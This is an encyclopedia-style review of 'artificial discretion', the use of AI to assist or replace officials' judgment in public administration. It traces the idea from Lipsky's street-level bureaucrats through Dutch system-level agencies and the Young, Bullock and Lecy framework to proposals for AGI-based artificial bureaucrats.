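# Artificial discretion: AI taking over administrative judgment in government

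## Administrative discretion and its movement from officials to computer systems

Artificial discretion is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to assist or replace the judgment that public officials exercise when they apply rules to individual cases, such as whether a family qualifies for a benefit or whether the police should arrest someone. Matthew Young, Justin Bullock and Jesse Lecy proposed the term in 2019 in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, along with a framework for comparing AI with a human official one task at a time. Other scholars dispute the idea. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that an algorithm is not a site of discretion at all, and that automation can reduce the discretion of the people around it. Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, warns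 that governments that replace civil servants with AI risk losing judgment that is backed by reasons and for which someone is accountable. Much official judgment had already moved into software well before anyone described that software as intelligent.

### What officials decide

Administrative discretion is the freedom that law and policy leave a public official to judge how a rule applies to a case. A warden writing a parking ticket has almost none. The fine for staying more than an hour in a one-hour bay is a fixed sum, so two wardens who see the same car should write the same ticket. A police officer who answers a call to a domestic dispute usually has a great deal. Within minutes, the officer has to work out from conflicting accounts what happened and who is in danger, and then decide whether to arrest someone, separate the couple, call a social worker or leave. The law limits each of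 these actions but often does not specify which one to take.

Bullock and Young (2020), in *Risk Management in the AI Era*, describe discretion as an official's classification of an object or event, which may trigger action by the organisation. Both cases fit this description. The warden classifies a car as overdue, and the police officer classifies a bruise as the result of an assault or an accident. The cases differ in how much the official still does not know when classifying.

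The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the standard account of officials in the police officer's position. *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969) defined street-level bureaucrats as public employees who deal constantly with citizens, have considerable independence and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. Its main cases were police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) argued that these employees make policy, because their individual decisions add up to what the agency does, whatever the legislature intended.

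Lack of time is one reason officials develop shortcuts. A police officer who breaks up a bar fight may arrest both men because he can't find out who started it. A judge in a big-city court with tens of thousands of cases a year cannot study each one. Once a whole office uses the same shortcut, the public experiences it as the rule.

Discretion also comes from the wording of the rules. Many rules leave the decisive question open. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) gives the example of an inspector who must judge whether a breach of fire-safety conditions is serious enough to revoke a permit. Writing more rules does not reliably reduce discretion, because staff who cannot apply them all have to choose which ones to apply. Lipsky found that welfare regulations were so long and so often revised that staff could follow only the most basic of them, and that police officers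 could not make an arrest for every offence they saw in a day.

Lipsky recognised that officials could use discretion unfairly. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, adopted a rule meant to stop staff from choosing tenants. Applicants would receive offers only from the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and those who refused would go to the bottom of the list. Many employees wanted to keep serving the elderly white applicants whom the agency had traditionally favoured. In their everyday work, they regained the discretion the rule was meant to remove by telling those applicants how to qualify as emergencies and by managing to find their files in an office where files often went missing.

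Lipsky acknowledged that some jobs, such as traffic duty and processing gun-permit applications, involve little discretion, but he expected discretion to last in others. He argued that no one can write instructions for every hostile encounter a police officer may face, and that the public wants judges to consider the particular offender as well as the offence. He added that discretion supports officials' self-respect and clients' belief that officials can help them, and so lends legitimacy to the welfare state.

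### One student grant in three kinds of office

In 1980 Lipsky wrote that society was not prepared to hand decisions about people to machines. The Dutch office that awarded student grants had installed its first computers about fifteen years earlier. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows that office through three stages. Who handled grant applications differed greatly from one stage to the next.

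Before the mid-1960s, the student aid office was a street-level bureaucracy. An official read the student's file, judged whether the applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and set the amount. If the parents kept a small shop without proper accounts, the official estimated their income. He might telephone the student or ask the dean how the student was doing. Women could receive less than men on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw an applicant arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. The official handling the file held the discretion, and the main check on him was a superior's signature.

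Computers turned the office into a screen-level bureaucracy by standardizing its work from the last step back to the first. Initially they only stored records and printed letters. But standard letters required a fixed set of possible decisions, which required a standard assessment, which determined the facts the office had to collect. By the early 1980s the computer proposed an award and the official pressed a button to accept or reject it. A 1986 statute then spelled out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officials. They typed in the students' forms, and the software calculated the awards and printed the letters. Someone with authority to judge a case looked at it only if the student objected. The objections department kept a little discretion, and the rest moved into the statute and the software.

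Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the screen-level office, the halfway stage, may be the worst of the three from a constitutional point of view. They cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that most errors occurred where a computer system gave officials incomplete support, because the officials relied on it too heavily.

A reorganisation that began around 1996 moved the agency towards the last stage, the system-level bureaucracy. Students enter their own data electronically, the system draws income figures from the tax authority and personal details from the municipality, and nobody at the agency handles the application. The remaining staff build and maintain the systems, manage production, or answer questions and objections. Discretion now belongs to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who must define each vague term in the law and decide which databases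 to connect. An administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules that designers had built into the student finance system. Such an error affects every applicant to whom the rule applies, while an official's error affects only the applicants that official handles.

The change removed the sewing discount and the glance out of the window at the car park, but also the official who could notice that a case was unusual. Bovens and Zouridis regard the resulting rigidity as a new form of arbitrariness. They limit their claim to "decision factories", large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law. Statutes with an if-then structure convert easily into code, unlike those that require an official to weigh several interests. Bovens and Zouridis leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow the same path.

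Zouridis and colleagues report that in 2014 software settled 77% of Dutch child benefit applications and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens filed each year. Officials handled the cases that the system flagged as possible fraud and those for which it lacked data, such as births abroad. The software therefore also selected the cases that officials judged. Zouridis and colleagues also cite Dutch research which found that staff in system-level agencies kept room for interpretation, which the automated process hid from outside view.

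### Rules that nobody wrote

The software in these Dutch agencies applied rules that people had written. A designer read the statute and turned it into a calculation or a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a result. Even IT experts could hardly trace the rules in the two old systems that Zouridis and colleagues examined, but a person had chosen each one.

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software derives its own rules from data instead of following rules written by people. Bullock and Young describe the most prominent kind, the artificial neural network, a program made of many connected layers and loosely modelled on nerve cells. Developers feed it examples, and training strengthens the connections that lead to correct answers and weakens those that lead to wrong ones. After enough examples, the network can classify new cases without anyone having specified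 how.

Suppose the Dutch grants office had trained such a network on its oldest files and treated the officials' awards as the correct answers. The network would probably have reproduced the lower awards to women, even though no designer had written anything about sewing into it. The designers would still have exercised discretion when they chose the files and decided what counted as correct, but they would have had to test the finished system to learn what rule they had put into force. Bovens and Zouridis's account of who holds discretion therefore does not apply unchanged to AI, and Zouridis and colleagues say they had not yet dealt with AI. Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) later suggested that AI may speed up the move to system-level bureaucracy, even in organisations that had resisted it.

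### Bullock's test: complexity and uncertainty

Bullock's conference paper *Reforming Administration* (2018) raised the possibility that intelligent machines might soon be the best way to make administrative decisions, at both street level and system level. His solo essay "Artificial Intelligence, Discretion, and Bureaucracy" (2019) divides the work between people and machines more cautiously.

Bullock starts from the premise that intelligence is central to discretion, according to Université Laval's *L’intelligence artificielle dans l’administration publique*, a French-language summary of the essay. Using discretion means understanding the circumstances of a case, including its complexities and unknowns, and then deciding. People can do this, but their rationality is limited, and bias and error affect their decisions. If AI is another form of intelligence, with its own strengths and weaknesses,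 it makes sense to ask which form suits which task.

McCann's objection applies to the step from intelligence to discretion. One can accept that discretion requires intelligence and still deny that intelligence is enough, since an official also holds legal authority and commits herself to the decision she makes. Bullock's premise supports comparing how well people and machines decide, but it does not by itself show that a machine can hold discretion in the sense that a caseworker does.

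Bullock argued that the effect computers had had on discretion by 2019 depended on the task. Discretion shrinks in running a library, catching drivers who run red lights or processing student loans, but it can grow in firefighting and policing, where staff meet complicated and uncertain situations. This position lies between two camps. Some researchers thought that automation was steadily eliminating the discretion of front-line staff. Their critics replied that this view treated the effects of technology as inevitable, defined discretion too narrowly, rested on limited evidence and ignored how staff used their tools.

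Bullock sorts tasks by complexity and uncertainty. Complexity is how many elements a task has and how much they depend on one another. Uncertainty is how much is unknown about the facts, the outcomes or the right goal when the decision is made. He favours AI for tasks that are low in both, partly because it could remove favouritism and discrimination, and would leave tasks that are high in both to people. The grid of four tasks below illustrates the possible combinations and is not Bullock's own.

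| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Low complexity** | Fining the owner of a car that a camera photographed running a red light | Deciding whether to inspect a restaurant after one anonymous complaint |
| **High complexity** | Calculating a pension for a worker with complete records under several successive schemes | Responding to a domestic dispute |

Bullock's advice is clearest for the red-light fine and the domestic dispute. The facts of the pension case are known, and its complexity lies largely in the work of figuring out how the schemes interact and writing it down. The restaurant complaint is harder to classify. A model trained on past inspections could reduce the uncertainty about the facts by estimating the chance that the complaint is true, but past inspections can't show whether the city ought to concentrate its few inspectors on likely offenders or spread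 them evenly. Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about goals therefore call for different uses of AI, even when a task is equally high in both.

Legislation can also change how much judgment a task requires. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver assessed him and chose between a warning and a ticket, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Then the Netherlands moved such offences into administrative law, with fixed fines and cameras. Bovens and Zouridis report that a missing sign no longer made any difference, although the facts about road signs were no more certain than before. Bullock's two criteria do not distinguish a task that looks suitable for AI because it is simple from one that looks suitable because a legislature has removed the circumstances that once called for judgment.

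The essay is theoretical and includes no measured comparison of people and machines. Its advice is based on what AI could do in 2019, and Bullock expected the boundary to shift. He also warned that, even for the tasks he would automate, AI is cheap to scale, spreads quickly, and can put psychological distance between an agency and the people whose cases it decides. He argued that in system-level agencies, discretion grows among the designers and programmers, and that some of those programmers may themselves be AI.

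This solo essay classifies tasks by both complexity and uncertainty. A year later, Bullock and Young tie the discretion a task requires to its uncertainty alone. The joint article by Young and colleagues instead uses task specificity and environmental complexity, so a task's place in the essay's scheme does not determine its place in the article's.

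## The 2019 framework: comparing AI with a human official, task by task

Young and colleagues use the term "artificial discretion" for both a program that issues fines on its own and one that gives a caseworker a risk score to consider. They define discretion as carrying out tasks that require nontrivial decisions. This definition is based on the work involved and leaves out the legal authority behind a decision, though critics such as McCann consider that authority essential.

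### The decision task and its human baseline

The framework's unit of comparison is the decision task, a single occasion when an agent uses discretion to make a decision. A job contains many such tasks. In one week a housing officer may judge whether a payslip is genuine, whether an applicant counts as homeless and which family should get a vacant flat. Considering each task separately gives a manager a more precise answer than asking whether AI could replace the officer. The manager may decide, for example, to automate the payslip check but leave the choice of family to the officer.

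For each task, Young and colleagues compare AI with an unaided public official working in the same setting. To be worth using, AI therefore has to do better than the agency's actual officials, given their caseloads and information, but it does not have to be perfect.

Some uses of AI have no such baseline because governments could never have hired enough people to do the work, such as checking satellite images of every farm in a country each week. Young and colleagues accept that a human official may be the wrong comparison in these cases. They add that these cases complicate the argument that AI saves money, because governments may create new programmes instead of making existing ones cheaper.

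Young and colleagues compare AI with human officials on five criteria from the political scientist Lester Salamon: effectiveness, efficiency, equity, manageability and political feasibility. Salamon studied the tools governments use, such as grants, vouchers and regulation, and how the choice of tool affects what a programme achieves. Young and colleagues treat artificial discretion as another such tool.

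### Five faults of human discretion

The case for AI starts from five faults that Young and colleagues find throughout administrative decision-making:

- **Inaccurate prediction.** Officials misjudge what will happen when much depends on it, as in placing a child in foster care or granting a small business loan.
- **Inconsistency.** Managers differ in accuracy, and the same manager may decide differently when tired or upset.
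- **Bias.** Police officers, for example, issue citations at inconsistent rates.
- **Corruption.** Officials can use their discretion to gain influence, for instance by awarding lucrative contracts to political allies.
- **Labour cost.** Agencies pay people to do semi-routine work, such as processing permit applications, that requires only some discretion.

AI may correct one of these faults without correcting the others. A program that always gives the same answer to the same file removes inconsistency, but the answer may still be wrong. Young and colleagues expect less corruption because AI ties decisions more closely to the data. That would stop an official from ignoring the file to help a friend, but someone could still falsify the file or steer the software contract to an ally.

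### Three uses of AI and three levels of government

Young and colleagues distinguish three main uses of AI in government. It can turn images, sensor readings or text into structured data, as when software reads handwritten forms into a database. It can find patterns in large data sets and make predictions that help a person decide. Or it can automate a task and remove the person altogether.

They recommend automation for tasks that need little discretion, where it saves money and spares people dull, repetitive work that they often do badly. Where a task is less structured, data are scarce or good outcomes are hard to define, they recommend decision support. Bullock, Hammond and Krier summarise the framework more strictly in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). In their reading, the narrow AI systems of the time should decide alone only where a decision is clear, repeatable and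 fairly simple. In more complex tasks, AI should gather and analyse data for the people who make the decision.

Young and colleagues also say that automation can be appropriate when the quality of discretion varies significantly between officials. This second reason to automate fits poorly with the first, because officials often vary most where they have the most discretion. Judges, for example, may give very different sentences for similar crimes, and few people would call sentencing a low-discretion task. The advice on scarce data is also problematic, because a predictive model needs past cases to learn from. In a rare kind of case, AI may help more by organising the file than by predicting the outcome.

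Federal practice in the United States has mostly followed the cautious version. In 2023 the government began an inventory of its AI uses, which listed more than 1,000. Bullock, Hammond and Krier report that most of these uses created data, simplified it or supported decisions. They found no AI agents that completed varied and complex tasks on their own.

Young and colleagues also sort tasks by how many people they involve. One official can carry out a micro-level task, a meso-level task takes a team or an organisation, and macro-level tasks set policy or shape institutions. The more people a task requires, the more each person's discretion depends on everyone else's. Tasks at the same level can need different amounts of discretion. Writing a parking ticket and responding to a domestic dispute are both micro-level, but only the second leaves the official a wide choice.

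### Effectiveness: an unknown threshold

Young and colleagues expect AI to be more effective than people in many tasks that need little discretion. They give the example of AI reading the amounts and signatures on handwritten cheques, which staff once had to verify by hand. For tasks that need more discretion, they admit that nobody knows at what point AI's effectiveness begins to decline and a human official becomes the better choice. They advise agencies to be cautious, especially with automation.

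This admission limits the practical advice considerably. Almost everyone can agree on the parking ticket and the domestic dispute. The uncertain cases lie between them and include much of a welfare state's work, such as deciding whether someone left a job for good reason or is too ill to work. An agency would also learn little from a 2019 test about a system it buys today.

An agency could look for the threshold by giving officials and AI the same cases and checking both against the right answers, but few agencies have a record of those answers. *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens* (Young, Compton and colleagues, 2023) describes an exception, unemployment insurance in the United States. Every week each state must draw a random sample of paid and denied claims and reinvestigate every step of each decision. The auditors record any error, its cost and who was responsible.

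*Using artificial intelligence to identify administrative errors in unemployment insurance* (Young, Himmelreich and colleagues, 2022) used 16 years of these audits to test whether machine learning could detect officials' mistakes. The best of the seven models was a boosted random forest, which combines many decision trees. It was more accurate than every deep learning model tested. When the researchers gave rare outcomes more weight, the models caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. An agency using such a tool would have to decide how many sound decisions it was willing to reopen to find one more mistake. Accuracy figures cannot settle that choice, and the tool's effectiveness depends on it.

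### Efficiency: when a system pays for itself

Young and colleagues favour AI most clearly on efficiency. They argue that efficiency does not depend on how much discretion a task needs. Once AI can complete a task, repeating it costs very little, so AI is more efficient than a person. In their conclusion, however, they note that designing a system has high fixed costs, so AI is usually cost-effective only when an agency handles many cases.

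The following example uses invented figures that are not from the article. Suppose an agency spends $1 million to build a system, an official's decision costs $20 and an AI decision costs $1. The agency then saves $19 per case and breaks even after about 52,600 cases, which would take more than five years at 10,000 cases a year.

Now suppose that the AI makes 2 percentage points more errors than the officials and that each error costs $500. The extra errors cost an average of $10 per case, which reduces the saving to $9 and raises the break-even point to about 111,000 cases. In general:

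Break-even cases = cost of building the system ÷ (cost of a human decision − cost of an AI decision − extra error rate × cost of an error)

| AI's error rate compared with officials' | Net saving per case | Cases needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points lower | $29 | about 34,500 |
| The same | $19 | about 52,600 |
| 2 points higher | $9 | about 111,000 |
| 3 points higher | $4 | 250,000 |
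| 3.8 points higher or more | None | Never |

A cheaper system would lower the break-even point but not change the last row. An agency that adapted a general-purpose language model for $50,000 would break even after about 2,600 cases if the model made no more errors than its staff. If the model's error rate were 3.8 percentage points higher than the staff's, the agency would still never recover its money, and if the gap were any larger, each additional case would add to the loss.

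The result also depends on who pays for the errors. If an agency wrongly refuses a benefit and the claimant does not appeal, the claimant bears the loss. The agency's accounts would still show the system breaking even at 52,600 cases. This is one reason to take seriously Young and colleagues' warning against giving cost reductions too much weight.

### Equity: two standards of comparison

On equity, Young and colleagues favour neither AI nor human officials in general. They think AI can serve fair and discriminatory ends equally easily. They are particularly concerned about predictive policing, in which software forecasts which people or places are likely to be involved in crime. If the police have patrolled one neighbourhood more heavily than others, their records will show more offences there, and software that learns from those records may send even more patrols to the same neighbourhood.

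The 2019 framework has two standards for judging AI's effect on equity, the ideal of full equality and what would happen without AI. A system can fall far short of full equality and still be much more equitable than the alternative without AI.

*Administrative Errors and Race* (Compton, Young and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the article, analysed individual claims from 53 US unemployment insurance programmes between 2002 and 2018. It compared agency errors across racial and ethnic groups using logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how the odds of an event vary with other factors. Non-white claimants were more likely than white claimants to receive too little money because of an error. Compared with face-to-face contact, automated contact with the agency lowered the likelihood of an error for all groups, including Black and Hispanic claimants, but some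 disparities persisted.

Automation therefore did better than the human alternative but did not produce equality. The results support the hope that less personal contact can mean fewer mistakes, although claimants who deal with an agency in person may differ from other claimants in ways that affect errors. The study also covers automated dealings between claimants and agencies, not AI that judges whether someone deserves a benefit, so it cannot show how a machine-learning system would treat the same claimants.

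Decision support complicates the comparison further, because the final decision comes from a person and a tool together. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that racial and socioeconomic disparities stayed the same after one such tool was introduced, although they would have been substantially larger if the tool had decided alone.

### Manageability and political feasibility

Manageability concerns how hard a tool is to run. Automation appeals to elected officials because they gain control when there are fewer employees who might pursue their own aims. If software had assigned the flats, the Boston housing staff could not have lost and found files to suit themselves. But Young and colleagues point out that AI also creates management problems. Because AI is so easy to scale, governments are tempted to take on overambitious projects and build needlessly complex systems.

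Young, Compton and colleagues later found evidence that complexity and automation can be a bad combination. They examined audits from all 50 states between 2002 and 2018, and scored the complexity of each state's rules by counting how many of five features they had, such as a waiting period or a larger benefit for people with dependants. State agencies were wholly or partly responsible for errors in 7.34% of claims, or about 64 of the 874 claims in an average yearly audit. Each additional feature was associated with 3.7 more of these errors per audit.

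The effect of electronic filing depended on how complex the rules were. Under simple rules, error rates were about the same however many people filed electronically. Under complex rules, the error rate was about 2.5 times as high when electronic filing was common as when it was not.

This result and the same four researchers' finding that automated contact reduced errors could both be true, because the study of race compares individual claims, while the later one compares the total error rates of whole states. Online claims could contain fewer errors than face-to-face ones even as a state's total rose, for instance because the state had cut experienced staff to pay for software. Young, Compton and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that the software may not follow the law faithfully or that agencies may fail to update it when the rules change. They cannot tell from their data which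 explanation is right, and electronic filing is a much simpler technology than AI.

The 2019 article lists other dangers that a manager might not notice at first. Government may become less transparent and accountable, and staff may lose contact with the tasks they learn from. Young and colleagues also mention a greater capacity for administrative evil, meaning serious harm done by officials who follow normal procedure and may not realize they are doing wrong. The loss of learning could eventually weaken the framework's own test, because after ten years of automation an agency may no longer employ anyone who can decide the cases well enough to provide a human baseline.

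Political feasibility requires that the public and politically active groups regard the use of AI as legitimate, and that its supporters have enough political will behind them to overcome any opposition. Young and colleagues say that nobody has yet established what counts as a legitimate use, at any level of discretion. They expect people to accept AI most readily where it achieves something widely seen as good that human minds could not achieve. That would favour new services over replacing existing staff, although savings are easiest to calculate when AI replaces staff.

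### Parking tickets, foster care and programme design

Young and colleagues mention all three of these tasks, but the assessments below apply their criteria further than they do.

A parking ticket is the easiest case for automation. A camera can record when a car arrives and leaves, the volume is high and a mistaken fine is relatively cheap to refund. Using a camera also prevents wardens from favouring people they know, although the city still decides which streets get cameras. The main difficulty is manageability, since a city that can fine every driver who is one minute late may start to do so. Even a task with a fixed rule may have depended on officials who chose when not to enforce it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier describe a similar problem with stop signs. US drivers often roll slowly through an empty junction, and the law leaves it to police officers whether to punish them. Tesla's driving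 software learned the habit from human drivers, and the federal road safety regulator recalled the software in 2022.

Foster-care placement is a candidate for decision support. The potential benefit is large because caseworkers must predict danger to a child and sometimes get it wrong. But effectiveness is hard to measure. An agency may learn that a child it left at home came to harm, but it cannot observe what would have happened at home to a child it removed. A model trained on past removals may reflect which families the agency watched most closely as well as which children were in danger.

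A small increase in errors could also cancel the savings from full automation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a caseworker's assessment costs $2,000, an AI assessment $1 and a wrong placement $100,000. Two extra errors per hundred cases would cancel the entire saving, even before counting the cost of building the system. Many people would also object to putting a price on a wrongly separated family, and a government that let software remove children on its own would struggle to convince the public that this was legitimate.

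Programme design fits the framework least well. Designing a new housing benefit involves ministers, civil servants, legislators and interest groups, who may disagree about what the benefit is for. No single official's work can serve as a baseline, and there is no set of identical past decisions with known right answers. Comparing efficiency also helps little, because a government designs the benefit once and cannot spread the cost of a purpose-built system over thousands of cases. AI can still help with smaller tasks, such as sorting public comments or forecasting how many people will apply. A manager can compare AI with an official on each of these tasks, but the results will not show whether the benefit should go to the poorest tenants or to those who have waited longest.

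## How Bullock and his co-authors extended and revised the framework

A manager who follows the 2019 framework assesses one task at a time. An agency that automates thirty of its fifty tasks one at a time may become a different kind of organisation without anyone deciding that it should. Bullock and several co-authors addressed this problem in 2020. By 2025 Bullock was arguing that sufficiently capable AI would reverse the framework's advice on tasks that need a lot of discretion.

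### From the task to the agency

Bullock, Young and Wang (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Form, and Discretion in Public Service*, compare health insurance auditing with policing. An auditor checks whether an insurance programme should have paid a claim, working from records and coverage rules that leave limited room for judgment. Software can run much the same check on every claim. A police officer's work depends far more on judgment. A burglary forecast may change where she patrols, but she must still decide whether to stop someone there.

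Bullock, Young and Wang conclude that AI's effect on discretion is "nonlinear and nonmonotonic" across the range from street-level to system-level agencies, meaning that the effect changes by uneven amounts along that range, increasing in some parts and decreasing in others.

In a hypothetical example, AI removes 5% of the judgment calls that staff make in a street-level agency. It adds 5% in a screen-level agency, because staff now have to judge when to overrule the software, and removes 40% in a system-level agency. Extrapolating from the first two agencies would wrongly predict an even larger increase in the third.

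Two cases cannot establish the shape of such a curve, since a straight line fits any two points. The finding is more useful as a warning that a tool may affect discretion quite differently in an audit office and a police station. It also complicates the human baseline, because if AI speeds up the move to system-level bureaucracy, as Bullock, Young and Wang suggest, each round of automation changes the job of the official the manager uses as a comparison for the next system.

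### Five routes to administrative evil

*Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil* (Young, Himmelreich, Bullock and Kim, 2021) examined how AI could lead an agency to do serious harm while its staff follow normal procedure. Bullock, Hammond and Krier list five routes to such harm that the article identified: quantification bias, organizational value misalignment, technical inscrutability, AI exuberance and control centralization.

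Quantification bias is the tendency to give more weight to what people can count. The office counts the money it recovers, so managers may judge their software by that figure and overlook families who go without necessities to repay money they never owed. Organizational value misalignment occurs when a system's goals differ from the agency's. For example, an agency that exists to support poor households might run software that a contractor built to recover as much money as possible. Technical inscrutability means that staff cannot see how the system reached a result. A caseworker who can't find out why the system flagged a family is unlikely to notice if the reason was bad.

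AI exuberance is enthusiasm for AI that exceeds the evidence. For example, a director might buy a system because other agencies have one, without anyone checking whether it works in their own office. Control centralization shifts decisions from many officials to a few managers and designers. Among fifty caseworkers, someone may refuse to apply a cruel policy, but if three people set the rules for every case, only those three have to agree to it. Dispersed control can also protect bad conduct, as when Boston's housing staff evaded a rule meant to integrate the city's housing projects.

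Roy Heidelberg, a public administration scholar at Louisiana State University, argues that administrative evil is the ordinary moral condition of modern bureaucracy, because bureaucracy is designed to replace judgment with procedure, and that AI continues this process. If he is right, the fraud office could correct all five faults and still harm people without anyone thinking about it. The list of routes is more practical because a manager can act on each one, for instance by counting wrongly accused families as well as money recovered.

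### Weber, Simon and the loss of human control

Bullock, Young and Himmelreich were among the seven editors of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, whose chapters began to appear online in 2022. In one chapter, *The Challenge of AI Governance for Public Organizations*, Bullock, Huang and colleagues (2022) draw on the sociologist Max Weber and the political scientist Herbert Simon to examine two dangers of AI in public agencies, dehumanization and the loss of human control.

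Weber described an ideal type of bureaucracy, a hierarchy of offices with defined powers and written records. Its trained, full-time officials apply rules that anyone in the post can learn. Simon started from the limits of the individual official, who can consider only a few options, makes mistakes and has little time for each decision. He called this bounded rationality and saw organisations as arrangements for handling information and decisions.

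Bullock, Huang and colleagues identify six challenges that AI poses to bureaucracies of this kind. Human officials have fewer tasks, managers lose control, and the structure of the agency changes. AI also changes the limits on decision-makers, because software and people are bad at different things. The agency has to keep its values aligned, and the balance between formal and informal communication shifts. A student who types her details into a database has no equivalent of the Dutch grants official's informal phone call to a dean. Bullock and his colleagues think that agencies can use AI and still preserve human dignity and control, but that Weber's and Simon's theories may become less relevant as people and machines come to run bureaucracies together.

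*Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) explains why a remedy for the loss of control can make dehumanization worse. Tighter control helps when a system does not work as intended, but it may not address the objection that government has turned people's lives into something to calculate, because even a fair, transparent and accountable system promotes calculation as an ideal. An agency that responds to this objection with more audits and metrics could regain control of its software and treat claimants more impersonally than before. The paper accepts that less discretion for officials also leaves people less exposed to arbitrariness and chance. Many of the women who received smaller student grants because they could sew, for example, would presumably have preferred to have their grants calculated impersonally.

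### When to replace a human process

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in the handbook chapter *Assessing Automated Administration*, stay closer to the 2019 framework. They too compare AI with the people who do the work now, and they are critical of how well people decide. They cite research suggesting that algorithms could reduce jailing before trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime, and could help regulators find up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules. Both figures are estimates of what a tool could achieve if officials used it, not results from actual use.

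Their main addition is a set of conditions that an agency should check before it compares anything:

- It has the money, expertise and computing resources to build, test and oversee the system.
- It can state the goal precisely enough for a machine to optimise it.
- It has data on a large number of similar cases.
- Those data fit the people and circumstances to which it will apply the system.

None of the conditions has to hold perfectly, but if an agency cannot meet them even minimally, Coglianese and Lai advise against automation.

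The demand for a precise goal excludes even "fairness" until someone has defined it and decided how much accuracy to give up for it. Officials often have discretion because the legislature left such choices open, so an agency that has made them has already used a good deal of discretion before the system handles its first case. General-purpose language models loosen the demand in practice, since a manager can tell one to be reasonable, and they may also need fewer of the agency's own past cases. But the manager then knows less about which definition of "reasonable" the agency has adopted.

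Once the conditions hold, Coglianese and Lai would have the agency compare how well each process performs the task and how it affects its users and society. The acceptable trade-off depends on the stakes. A postal service might tolerate a few more missorted letters if automation made sorting much cheaper, but a regulator should not accept more errors to save money when checking offshore oil rigs for safety risks. The stakes also affect how much public justification a system needs. A chatbot that resets staff passwords can run unsupervised without much controversy, while a tool that helps to award valuable licences may lead to lawsuits even if it only advises.

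Coglianese and Lai find no intrinsic barrier to such systems in US law. When courts decide what due process requires, they weigh the private interests affected, the risk of error and the cost to the government, so a system that makes fewer errors for less money could pass quite easily. They also argue that software could be more accountable than an official, because its designers have to state its goal exactly. Their legal conclusion covers what courts are likely to permit, but citizens may ask for more, so they also advise agencies to plan for controversy and consult the public.

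### Checking disability decisions at the Social Security Administration

Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, give the handbook's most detailed example of AI in work that requires a lot of discretion. The US Social Security Administration decides whether people are too disabled to work. An adjudicator goes through up to five questions, the last of which is whether the claimant could do any other job that exists in significant numbers, given their age, education, experience and remaining abilities. About 1,500 judges hold hearings for claimants who challenge a refusal, and different judges can reach very different decisions on similar claims. Between 2008 and 2019, nearly 110,000 people died while waiting for a final decision on appeal.

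The agency's Insight software checks written decisions for about 30 kinds of problem. For example, it can use the claimant's date of birth to flag a rule cited in the draft that is for a different age group. Insight doesn't decide any part of the claim or recommend a remedy, and its interface includes a reminder for staff to treat each flag as a starting point. Appeals staff have had the full system since late 2017 and hearing staff since late 2018.

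Glaze and colleagues contrast this case with the theory that AI has the most effect on tasks with little discretion, citing the 2019 article among others as sources for the theory. Insight shows that AI can be useful in judging disability claims. But Young and colleagues recommended decision support for this sort of work, so the case fits that advice better than Glaze and colleagues suggest.

The agency also made the work more uniform before it built the tool. Staff mapped its policies onto a decision tree with about 2,000 types of decision and made hundreds of changes to its procedural guidance. The people who drew the tree and wrote the guidance so took over some of the judgment about what makes a good decision. Discretion had moved in the same direction in the Dutch student grants office, although at Social Security a judge still decides the claim.

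A second model at the agency estimated which pending claims were likely to succeed, so that staff could handle those first. It marked about 10% of cases as likely awards, but on average only 2.5% to 3% ended in a fully favourable decision. The model was still useful for ordering the queue, because a false alarm only meant that staff reviewed a weak claim early. On those figures, about seven in ten of its awards would have been wrong if the agency had let the model grant benefits. The agency also hid the predictions from adjudicators to avoid influencing them.

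Internal studies link Insight to better work and faster processing, but Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, Table of Contents* lists Kurt Glaze as an employee of the agency and Gerald Ray as retired from it. Their account is therefore partly an insider's, so it is unusually informative about how the agency built the tool but less reliable as evidence that the tool worked.

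### AI agents as the default

Bullock, Hammond and Krier regard the old rule, that AI should decide alone only in low-discretion tasks, as advice for narrow systems. They then consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults in many kinds of mental work. Such a system could work as an artificial bureaucrat, an AI agent that fills a role in an agency and carries out varied tasks, whereas earlier systems had one fixed task. The idea comes from a 2020 paper by Bullock and Kyoung-Cheol Kim.

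They argue that the old rule existed because narrow systems coped badly with complicated cases. AGI would handle such cases at least as well as skilled officials, at greater scale and lower cost. Good governance would then "essentially demand widespread automation", and an agency would assign most tasks to an AI agent by default. Instead of a policy analyst, for instance, one agent could read the regulations, another could check the case law, and a third could ask outside parties for data. A human administrator would approve or reject the result. Officials would increasingly supervise agents, although people might still carry out welfare assessments in person or conduct delicate diplomacy.

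Bullock, Hammond and Krier expect AI to make decisions fairer as well as cheaper. Their main example is tax audits. The US tax agency often audits people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and these audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. Bullock, Hammond and Krier attribute this partly to the agency's simple, rules-based software, which can process these people's returns because they are uncomplicated. More capable AI could consider the context before starting an audit over a small discrepancy, and could also analyze the complicated returns of the rich.

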